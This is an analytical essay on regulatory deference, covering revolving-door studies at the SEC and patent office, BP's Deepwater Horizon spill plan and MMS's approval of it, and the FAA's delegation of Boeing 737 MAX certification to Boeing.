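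SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from them in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. The gap was wider for those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose later firms were at the 75th percentile for this work obtained 28 percent higher damages than those whose firms were in the middle of the range, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when they went to firms with many former SEC staff.

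deHaan and colleagues could not see the cases that the SEC investigated and dropped. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. The researchers tried an indirect check. They reasoned that SEC lawyers would find it hard to drop a case that was already in the news, so any leniency there should appear in the charges, and they found no sign of it. That is some reassurance, but well-publicized cases are also the ones in which a favour would be riskiest.

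Duchin and Wang's *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024) likewise found that senior federal regulators who had moved between the public and private sectors enforced rules more strictly.

### Why both results can be true

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The main SEC results compare lawyers with other lawyers, while the most convincing patent results compare an examiner's treatment of one firm with her treatment of the rest. Suppose an examiner grants 55 percent of applications in general and 65 percent of those from a firm she hopes to join, while her colleagues grant 70 percent of all applications. She looks tough compared with her colleagues, even though she favours the firm over other applicants.

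Employers also want different things. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC needs people who know how a strong case is built, and a tough SEC brings it business. A patent firm wants its applications granted, and it can see the examiner's name on the cover sheet of each decision. Firms in general seem to value what former officials know. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined top corporate staff at 12,869 firms and found that more than half had at least one person who had worked in a federal agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the past two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the former regulator's knowledge.

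Officials can also be lenient at one stage and strict at the next. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll records for 22 million federal employees to study people who were still in government. Federal employees whose base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, salaries bunched just below the threshold. On average, about half of the staff in these agencies accepted around $6,400 less in pay to avoid this restriction. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its salaries bunched only after the exemption ended.

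When that exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold suddenly had worse job prospects outside government, and they increased their enforcement activity compared with lawyers below it. Despite the apparent conflict, this result could be consistent with that of deHaan and colleagues, because a lawyer hoping for a private job could start fewer cases and still fight hard in the ones that reach court, where future employers are watching. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with bunched salaries issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork. That comparison is weaker because those agencies differ from others in their powers and the industries they regulate.

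A reviewer of contingency plans is probably in a position more like the patent examiner's than the trial lawyer's, because the applicant knows who made the decision and few outsiders notice a lenient approval. But a safety reviewer might be more careful, since a bad approval could lead to a public inquiry and a bad patent rarely does.

Even where job prospects make officials more lenient, restricting their careers may not help much. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate replacing the one-year ban with a two-year ban. In the simulation, leniency fell by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work in government fell by 0.13 percent. The effects were small partly because employees could stay just under the salary threshold.

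### Short of time, staff and finished assessments

Patent examiners' supervisors are a good example of deference inside an agency. By law, a supervisor must review every application an examiner decides. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own cases and are rewarded for their unit's output, which falls when they send work back. Examiners can also hand in many cases at once at the end of a reporting period, when the supervisor has no time to read them properly. Supervisors can therefore defer without any influence from applicants, and their position looks much like that of the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

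Low pay worsens the shortage of experienced reviewers. After two years, a patent examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, including bonuses. A patent agent in private practice needs no law degree and can expect $100,000 or more in most large cities, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann call this gap one of the main reasons for the patent office's high staff turnover. Low pay could therefore increase deference both by making industry jobs more tempting and by leaving the agency with fewer people who can follow a difficult submission. If a pay rise reduced deference, it would be hard to tell which effect was responsible.

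Fees from applicants are similarly ambiguous. They can pay for reviewers whom the legislature would not fund, but they also give applicants grounds to demand quick service. At the patent office, for instance, an applicant can pay between $1,000 and $4,000 for accelerated examination. Whether fees raise or lower the quality of review depends on whether the agency gets the extra staff before it has to speed up its reviews.

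Deadlines meant to speed up regulation may also give industry more influence over it. EPA issued 66 of the 90 air toxics rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed statutory deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe that public-interest groups brought most or all of these suits. The groups had good reason to sue, since large sources of toxic air pollution had been almost unregulated. But an agency in a hurry may rely more on the firms that already have the data. The groups would then have obtained rules sooner, but with more industry influence over their content. Wagner and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it. One test would be to compare the 66 rules with the other 24, though the comparison could mislead if EPA missed deadlines mainly on the hardest rules.

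As well as relying on firms, EPA commissioned an average of more than 20 contractor studies for each air toxics rule. In some cases, the contractors seem to have dealt with interest groups more than EPA's own staff did. An agency can hire contractors to provide analysis that the industry did not write, but it may lose their expertise when the contract ends.

Even an agency that has scientists can be unable to produce an estimate in time. The legal scholar William Boyd argues in *De-Risking Environmental Law* (2024) that this has happened to EPA because of demands for ever more elaborate quantitative risk assessment. Every assessment has uncertainties, so opponents can always ask for another study or a different model, and without a rule for when to stop, the agency keeps analysing. EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin has gone on for more than 30 years, with estimates that differ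 by a factor of a thousand. In 2008, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, warned that EPA's main database of chemical assessments was at serious risk of becoming obsolete because the agency could not routinely finish timely, credible assessments. Congress set new deadlines when it amended the chemicals law in 2016, but Boyd reports that EPA is already falling behind on them.

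Boyd calls quantitative risk assessment a political technology for constraining agencies. Delays in finishing assessments do not prove that on their own, because a small staff, difficult science and determined opposition from industry could each slow an assessment, and all three may have been at work. An unfinished assessment often leads to no rule at all rather than to deference. An agency depends on the firm's figure when it faces a deadline and has no figure of its own ready.

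His argument still matters to anyone who wants regulators to do more independent analysis. When a firm has a large conflict of interest, even a crude independent estimate is useful, but an agency that must wait for a precise one loses that benefit. The dioxin figures, however, show the danger of relying on crude estimates. They span a thousandfold range, which could justify almost any policy, so an agency that picked one number could be accused of choosing the policy first.

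Staffing and workload records can show that an agency had too few people for the files it received, but, like the dockets, they cannot show that a longer review would have changed the outcome. Better evidence would come from changes in workload that are unrelated to the quality of what firms submit, such as a sudden hiring freeze. The patent office's end-of-period rush comes close. If supervisors send back fewer cases during the rush than in a quiet week, the likely reason is lack of time rather than the prospect of a law firm job, since law firms' job offers do not follow the office's reporting calendar. A researcher would first have to check that examiners do not save their weakest work for the busiest day.

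## Accident inquiries into approved oil spill plans

Agency records rarely show what a more careful review of a firm's plan would have found. But after an accident, investigators can compare the plan with what happened and trace who approved it. The fullest record is of the blowout at BP's Macondo well on April 20, 2010, beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the sea floor until BP capped the well on July 15.

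### What BP told the regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, had approved a regional spill plan for all of BP's operations in the Gulf. In the June 30, 2009 edition, which was almost 600 pages long, BP listed walruses, sea otters, seals and sea lions among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. PEER, an association of public employees, suggested in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that someone had copied the passage from an Arctic plan. It also found that BP's web link for one equipment supplier led to a Japanese home shopping site. The Associated Press found dead phone numbers in the plan for the offices that handle stranded marine mammals, as reported in HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*.

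A phone number that no longer works can delay a rescue. The mention of walruses did no harm, but it suggests that nobody at MMS read the page closely.

BP also had no method for stopping a deepwater blowout. If its crew could not shut off the flow, BP promised to activate its spill plan and "assemble a team of technical experts", according to text read out at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010).

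BP's figures for recovering oil were badly wrong too. It planned for a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day from an exploratory well, and wrote that its contractors' skimming vessels could recover 491,721 barrels a day. In the copy of the plan at Rick's Blog's *BP Spill Response Plan*, the storage for those vessels totals 299,066 barrels. At the claimed rate, the tanks would have been full in under 15 hours unless other ships kept emptying them. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), a post on an environmental law blog, noted that BP gave the skimming capacity as 339,207 barrels a day elsewhere in the same plan. The two scenarios may have involved different vessels, but a reviewer with no knowledge of oil could have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

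### Predicted and actual

| Estimate | Before the blowout | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MMS: largest likely spill | 4,600 barrels | about 4.9 million barrels |
| BP: worst-case flow from an exploratory well | 250,000 barrels a day | about 57,000 barrels a day on average |
| BP: oil that skimmers could recover | 491,721 barrels a day | about 1,700 barrels a day on average |

Federal scientists later estimated that skimmers had collected about 3 percent of the oil. That is roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than a third of what BP had claimed it could collect in a single day. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, concluded in 2011 that the capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist".

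The comparison is slightly unfair to BP, because skimmers can collect only oil that reaches the surface, and responders also burned some of the oil, dispersed some with chemicals and captured some at the wellhead. But these factors fall far short of explaining a gap of almost 300 to 1.

Much of the gap probably came from the government's own formula. BP called its figure "derated", meaning it had already reduced the manufacturers' ratings. If it used the standard 20 percent factor, the equipment had a rated throughput of about 2.5 million barrels a day. That formula measures how fast the machines can pump, but oil on the open sea spreads into thin, broken patches, so a skimmer takes in a lot of water and has to travel between patches. An official who checked BP's multiplication might have found nothing wrong with it, even though the formula measured the wrong thing.

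BP, by contrast, had assumed a flow more than four times the real average, but was still unprepared for the actual spill.

In its environmental analysis of the central Gulf, MMS estimated the largest likely spill at 4,600 barrels, which the well released in about two hours. Jaffe and Olinger, in *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight*, reported that the agency had calculated this figure from spills between 1985 and 1999, before companies began drilling in deeper water with larger and more complex rigs. The figure may have been reasonable for a likely spill, but MMS was wrong not to analyse anything larger. As a result, the government's estimate was a poorer guide to the danger than the firm's.

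### How the plan got through

Federal rules generally required an operator to file a blowout scenario, with an estimate of the flow, the method for stopping it and the time needed to drill a relief well. In April 2008, an MMS notice exempted Gulf operators unless one of five conditions applied. *Rule change helped BP on Gulf project*, an Associated Press (AP) story in the Lawrence Journal-World, reports that one condition was a "surface facility" in water deeper than 1,312 feet. The Macondo well lay under almost 5,000 feet of water, but BP and an MMS official both took the term to mean a production platform, and Macondo was an exploratory well. BP therefore filed no blowout scenario for it. The official, who spoke anonymously, said MMS had changed the rules because parts of the scenario were impractical for some deepwater projects. A BP spokesman said the regional plan was detailed enough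 to deal with a blowout, though the AP found that it did not cover every point the rules required.

The environmental review became less demanding in a similar way. Since 1970, US agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality also required a worst-case analysis when an agency lacked important information about those effects. The council dropped this requirement in 1986 because, it said, the requirement produced speculation and misled the public. Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman (2011) argue in *Throwing Precaution to the Wind* that leaving out the worst case is what misleads people. They also note that the weaker rule that replaced it still covered unlikely catastrophes when credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, so in their view MMS broke the weaker rule too.

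MMS published two broad impact statements on the Gulf in April 2007. That October, it published a shorter assessment of the lease sale that included Macondo and found no significant effects that the earlier statements had missed. MMS treated BP's 2009 exploration plan as "categorically excluded", a label meant for routine actions that have no significant effect. It approved the plan that April in a one-page letter, less than a month after receiving it.

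BP had written in the exploration plan that a spill was unlikely. If one did happen, the company expected no significant harm, because the well was 48 miles from shore and BP believed it could respond. The regional plan detailed BP's ability to respond, using the skimmer figures. MMS therefore based its approval of the well partly on a recovery claim that nobody had tested.

MMS had little time to test exploration plans. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar told senators that, as he understood it, a 1978 law gave the agency 30 days to act on each one (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration*, 2010). The agency also routinely excluded plans from review. According to Jaffe and Olinger, 67 percent of the more than 6,200 exploration and development plans that companies had submitted since 2004 went ahead under such exclusions.

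Few other people had the chance to catch the errors. The National Commission found that MMS sent the industry's spill plans to no other federal agency for comment and passed only a small number of the Gulf plans to its own environmental office. The public could not comment on the plans, or even read the approved versions.

Other agencies reviewed MMS's environmental analyses, but none noticed how wrong MMS was about blowouts. In *Through Another's Eyes*, Doremus (2011) concludes that the reviewers did not appreciate how much depended on their work, could not pick out the parts that mattered, and lacked expertise in drilling. The National Commission adds that many of the environmental reviews for the Gulf relied on MMS's own analysis of spill risk, so they repeated its mistakes. Because these reviews shared the same analysis, they provided much less of a check than their number suggests.

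### What MMS already knew

If MMS was merely overloaded, it should have welcomed the good analysis it already had. Soraghan (2010), a reporter for the news service Greenwire, found that an environmental assessment for a Shell well in 2000 described how hard it would be to cap a deepwater blowout. In 2004, a consultant hired by MMS warned that the blowout preventers on new rigs might be unable to cut through the drill pipe at their maximum depth. MMS passed the warning to companies but did not require a more reliable device.

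Jaffe and Olinger describe emails and notes from 2006, when an MMS biologist concluded that a large spill in Alaska could harm local fish for three generations or more. That finding would have required the agency to write a full impact statement before its next lease sale. A supervisor wrote him a note that the delay would "not go over well with HQ". The biologist refused to change the section, a manager rewrote it, and the sale went ahead. The supervisor left MMS that December and later advised Shell, a major bidder for Alaskan leases.

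Lack of time does not explain why an agency would discard a finished analysis. But the note refers to pressure from headquarters, not from an oil company. MMS collected an average of $13 billion a year for the government, much of it from the industry it regulated, so it had its own reasons to keep leasing and might have favoured drilling even if no company asked it to. The Alaskan papers also concern a different office and a different sale, so they cannot show why officials in the Gulf accepted BP's plan.

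### Five companies, one text

An inquiry into one failed plan can't establish how often plans fail, but the House committee also obtained the plans of four companies whose wells had not blown out. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were "90 percent identical". He did not explain how his staff had measured this, but the examples are persuasive. Four of the five plans mentioned walruses. BP and two other companies listed a phone number for the same expert, who had died long before. Four companies used the same passage about assembling technical experts, changing only the company's name. The fifth company, Shell, had not supplied its well-control plan.

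Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said that a single contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans. The title pages only partly support this. ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) names the contractor as its developer, but Shell's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) credits it with the graphics.

Some of the repetition was harmless, because the companies relied on the same spill-response organization and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. A good shared template might even have been better than five amateur efforts. But all the plans had the same gaps. According to their plans, Chevron and Shell could each handle more than 200,000 barrels a day and ExxonMobil more than 150,000, using much of the equipment that was failing to contain BP's spill as the committee met.

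Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, defended the industry's expertise but agreed with the criticism of the documents. He said the plan had amounted to crossing one's fingers and hoping the blowout preventer worked.

### Alaska in 1989 and Michigan in 2010

The oil industry had been through something similar 21 years earlier. Alyeska, a consortium of oil companies, ran the tanker terminal at Valdez, Alaska, under a spill plan that the state had approved. The plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, which Alyeska considered highly unlikely. Alyeska expected to get equipment to a spill in Prince William Sound within about five hours. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in the sound and lost approximately 250,000 barrels, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. Alyeska's response barge took more than twice as long as planned to arrive because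 it was out of service and its equipment had to be loaded first.

Alyeska's scenario was therefore about the right size. The plan failed because the equipment was not ready. Officials could not have discovered that by reading the plan; they would have had to visit the dock or call a surprise drill.

The third case was an Enbridge pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, on July 25, 2010, ten days after BP capped its well. Control-room staff misread the alarms and twice restarted the pumps, and the company took 17 hours to discover the leak. About 20,000 barrels of heavy crude escaped, much of it into a creek and the Kalamazoo River. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2012 that Enbridge had failed to ensure that enough trained responders and equipment would be available. It also blamed the pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous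 Materials Safety Administration, for approving Enbridge's deficient spill plan.

That regulator had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees to review about 450 response plans. Operators must resubmit their plans every five years, so each full-time reviewer would have had about 60 plans a year and roughly four working days for each. That may be long enough to read a plan, but it leaves little time to visit a site, call the listed contractors or watch an exercise.

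MMS was also short of staff during the spill. According to a commission staff report quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to contain the well. One of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke had studied the Alaskan plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999), along with plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and for surviving a nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents". Organizations can plan usefully for events they have often dealt with, such as small harbour spills. For disasters that nobody has ever controlled, he argued, they produce similar documents, mainly to persuade people that the danger is manageable. Planners do this by likening the disaster to something familiar,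 for example by treating a huge spill in open water as a small one that needs more boats. They may well convince themselves, so they need not be lying. Clarke worried that such plans allow organizations to take on risks that the public would otherwise refuse.

BP's skimmer figure fits this description closely, since it came from adding up machines that work on small spills. The deepwater section of BP's plan fits too. According to commission text archived by the drilling contractors' association IADC, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except a relief well, which takes months to drill. It had to adapt shallow-water equipment or invent something new while the oil flowed.

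Clarke's theory is weaker at explaining who the plans were meant to reassure. MMS kept the spill plans from public view, so they could do little to reassure the public. BP may have wanted to reassure MMS, or itself. It may also have bought the cheapest document that would satisfy the rule. In its plan for the Macondo well, BP declared that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable", the wording of the legal standard. A stricter reviewer could have forced BP to do better if cheap compliance was the cause, but if Clarke is right, might have received a longer and more convincing fantasy, because nobody knew how to recover that much oil.

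The usual reply to Clarke is that planning is valuable even when the plan is wrong. Dwight Eisenhower said in 1957 that plans are worthless but planning is everything. He meant that an emergency never unfolds as expected, but people who have thought about it together will cope better. Planners also sign contracts and find out whom to call. Salazar told the Senate that more than 17,000 people and 750 vessels were at work within a month of the Macondo blowout, and BP already had contracts with the main spill-response companies.

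This is a good argument for planning, but it applies only to the people who do the planning. A company that buys most of its plan's text from a contractor gets the phone list and little of the practice. The argument does not justify treating the plan as evidence that a company can respond to a spill, as MMS did. These three inquiries cannot show how much the planning helped, since nobody knows how the responses would have gone without it.

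### What changed after 2010

Salazar divided MMS so that the people who collected revenue would no longer regulate safety. Under his plan, about 700 of the agency's 1,700 employees would collect royalties, 700 would handle leasing and permits, and 300 would enforce safety and environmental rules. The last two groups became BOEM and BSEE in 2011. The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but Doremus objects that it did nothing to improve environmental review, and PEER's director predicted that the same people would behave the same way in new agencies.

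Other changes addressed the failures more directly. In June 2010, the government withdrew the 2008 exemption, so operators again had to file a blowout scenario for each exploratory well, and BOEM now recalculates the flow. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced a joint company to build equipment for capping and containing a deepwater well. From November 2010, the government asked operators to show they had access to such equipment, and BSEE wrote this into its well-control rule in 2016. BSEE relaxed parts of that rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023. A capping device fills the largest gap in BP's plan, because engineers can build and test one in advance.

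The National Commission also wanted the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to review and approve spill plans, with a period for public comment. BSEE's 2015 manual still left approval to BSEE.

The commission looked to Alaska for a model of local oversight. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. The Prince William Sound council represents local towns, fishing crews, Alaska Native groups and others who would suffer from another spill. It reviews spill plans, observes drills and commissions its own research, but it cannot reject a plan. Alyeska funds the council under a contract but does not choose its members, and cannot stop paying just because it dislikes the advice. The commission proposed a similar body for the Gulf, paid for by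 leaseholders, with access to operators' records and the right to a written explanation whenever a company or agency declined its advice.

It is hard to say how much safer the council has made the sound, because tankers there also acquired double hulls and better escort tugs after 1989. The council campaigned for some of these improvements. Its members also have a strong reason to keep reading the plans after others have lost interest.

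The method for calculating skimmer capacity has changed least. In a notice to operators, BSEE (2012) said it would treat total recovery capacity as only one of several factors in judging a worst-case strategy. It later paid outside specialists to study the equipment in response plans, beginning with *Worst Case Discharge Analysis* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016). Yet the 20 percent factor is still in the federal code, so a company with enough skimmers under contract could still arrive at a total like BP's.

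## Accident inquiries into aircraft certification and nuclear plants

The Minerals Management Service was responsible for checking spill plans, but its staff barely read the ones they approved. In aviation, the US government has delegated much of the checking to manufacturers. Nuclear regulators still do the checking themselves, and in the United States they station inspectors at every plant. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, Fukushima Daiichi and Davis-Besse help show whether the poor review of spill plans was due only to understaffing, or whether better-equipped regulators make similar mistakes.

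### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. A federal statute lets the agency delegate this work to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme to delegate to whole companies. A company with an ODA runs a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. During the Boeing 737 MAX project, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives.

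Formally, the applicant shows that a design complies with the rules and the FAA finds that it does. When the FAA delegates a task, Boeing employees do both. The FAA meant to keep responsibility for novel and safety-critical features, but *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

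The FAA office that oversaw this work had 47 staff, including 25 engineers or technical project managers. Boeing's unit had 1,500 staff (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Seattle Times).

### How Boeing assessed MCAS

Boeing originally developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to fix a handling problem on the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. As a result, in some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the control column gave the pilot less resistance than the rules require. The MCAS software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

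The early version acted only in extreme high-speed turns that airline pilots hardly ever fly. It activated when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

Boeing then had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it should not. Certification engineers use a scale on which worse failures must be rarer. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" failure once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" failure once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

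That rating depended on how quickly pilots responded. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will react to this kind of failure within four seconds, which leaves plenty of time to recover. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft was by then going too fast to control.

If Boeing had planned for pilots that slow, it would probably have had to rate the failure as catastrophic, and it could not then have let MCAS depend on a single sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The four-second figure, like the 20 percent factor for oil skimmers, came from the government, and an official who checked Boeing's work against the guidance would have found that it complied.

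One pilot's slow response proves little about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to run more tests. A whistleblower later tested three crews in a simulator for an older 737. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a similar failure, and 49 to 62 seconds to finish correcting it. All three recovered. The sample was tiny and the simulator had no MCAS, but no crew came close to four seconds. Boeing's own tests had also been too easy because, according to the safety board, they moved the stabilizer without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. In a real flight, that fault sets off several other alarms at once.

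Boeing also had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. In June 2013, employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan. A Boeing contract promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. If Southwest had exercised all its options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

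In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS much stronger to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. It removed the g-force condition and let the software move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS would act again. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not analyse single or multiple failures of the stronger version. Deference began inside Boeing, where the chief project engineer approved this version on his engineers' advice. He told committee staff that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could act repeatedly.

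Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of the authorized representatives noticed the weak points. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Another concern about faulty readings came up after a test flight in June 2016, but Boeing colleagues discounted it and the representative did not take it to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test. The committee found no evidence that any of them had reported it, and the rules did not require them to.

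On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

### Whether Boeing hid MCAS or the FAA lost track of it

The main inquiries agree that the FAA did not understand MCAS when it certified the aircraft, but disagree about why. The House committee's staff blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA. Boeing replied in a September 2020 letter that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new.

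Boeing's reply may be true and still not answer the complaint. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that different groups of FAA staff had each learned something about MCAS, but nobody had combined the information. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

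The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, took a similar view. It first published a timeline of the certification, without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). In its full audit, released in February 2021, it concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS, so the FAA did not focus on it.

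Gates adds two details from the audit that make it less likely that Boeing simply concealed the change to MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that the system now worked at low speeds, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff, while playing down its importance. However, Boeing left its key assumptions about pilot reactions out of the safety assessment it submitted. When FAA engineers went back to that assessment after the Lion Air crash, they concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from it.

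The finding that everyone followed the process is more worrying than a finding of misconduct, because a company can dismiss an engineer who breaks the rules, but a process that produces a dangerous aircraft when people comply with it could do so again. The House committee's staff, who were much harsher about Boeing, drew the same conclusion after a compliant aircraft crashed twice in five months.

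MCAS is fairly weak evidence of capture, because the FAA had no rival estimate to ignore. The committee found stronger evidence in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. FAA specialists had objected to both, but FAA managers overruled the agency's own analysis and sided with Boeing.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff calculated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that these steps were in line with how the FAA usually assesses risk after an accident.

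### The defence of delegation

Delegation had many defenders before the crashes, and most of them still supported it afterwards. Ali Bahrami, then an executive at the Aerospace Industries Association, told Congress in 2013 that the industry had "over half a century of successful history with delegation" and asked for more. POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* points out that Bahrami had managed the FAA office in charge of Boeing before he joined the association, and returned to the FAA in 2017 as its head of aviation safety. His career is a reason to check his claim but doesn't disprove it.

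The safety record he referred to is real. Between February 2009 and the end of 2018, US scheduled airlines had one passenger death in an accident. The FAA says it lacks the staff to certify every design itself, and regulators in other countries delegate too. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), a panel the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, supported keeping delegation and recommended improving it.

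Aviation's safety record supports the argument for delegation less than it appears to. Flying became safer for many reasons, including better engines, simulators, collision warnings and systems for reporting mistakes, and nobody has separated out the effect of delegation. Airlines make millions of flights a year, but manufacturers certify few new designs, so even a long run of safe flights provides few tests of certification. Most of those flights also used aircraft that the FAA had certified before the ODA programme began.

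Delegation also changed over that time. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned the FAA to delegate only less critical work. In 2011, the inspector general found that the FAA's method for choosing which projects to examine tended to rate them as low risk even when the inputs suggested otherwise. According to POGO, 14 percent of 36 aerospace companies could make "low risk" design changes without a letter to the FAA before 2015, and 89 percent could by 2018. Experience from a period when the FAA supervised delegation more closely is limited evidence for delegation with less supervision.

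Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation required the agency to check that a firm's compliance staff were independent. At Boeing, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who answered a company survey in 2016 reported "undue pressure", and the inspector general concluded that Boeing's unit was not adequately independent. The MAX case is therefore a poor test of whether delegation to independent staff can work.

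### Boeing's authority since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with a revised MCAS that compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, supervisors who interfere with delegated staff face penalties, and the FAA again approves the individuals who do the delegated work. The FAA must also validate the assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. These rules cover most of what went wrong with MCAS.

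The act also required an outside review of companies with this authority. A panel of experts interviewed more than 250 people, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and published its conclusions in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against delegated staff, but that managers could still do so through salaries and the ranking that decides whom to furlough first. It made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA accepted all 53 in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

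In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. This was a failure of manufacturing rather than design, but it affected how much the FAA was willing to delegate. The agency had already stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years from June 2025, and in September 2025 it gave back some of the certificate work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

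Boeing's staff and the FAA inspect aircraft from the same production lines in alternating weeks, so comparing their results could be a useful test. If Boeing's staff find far fewer defects than the FAA does, the FAA has a reason to investigate.

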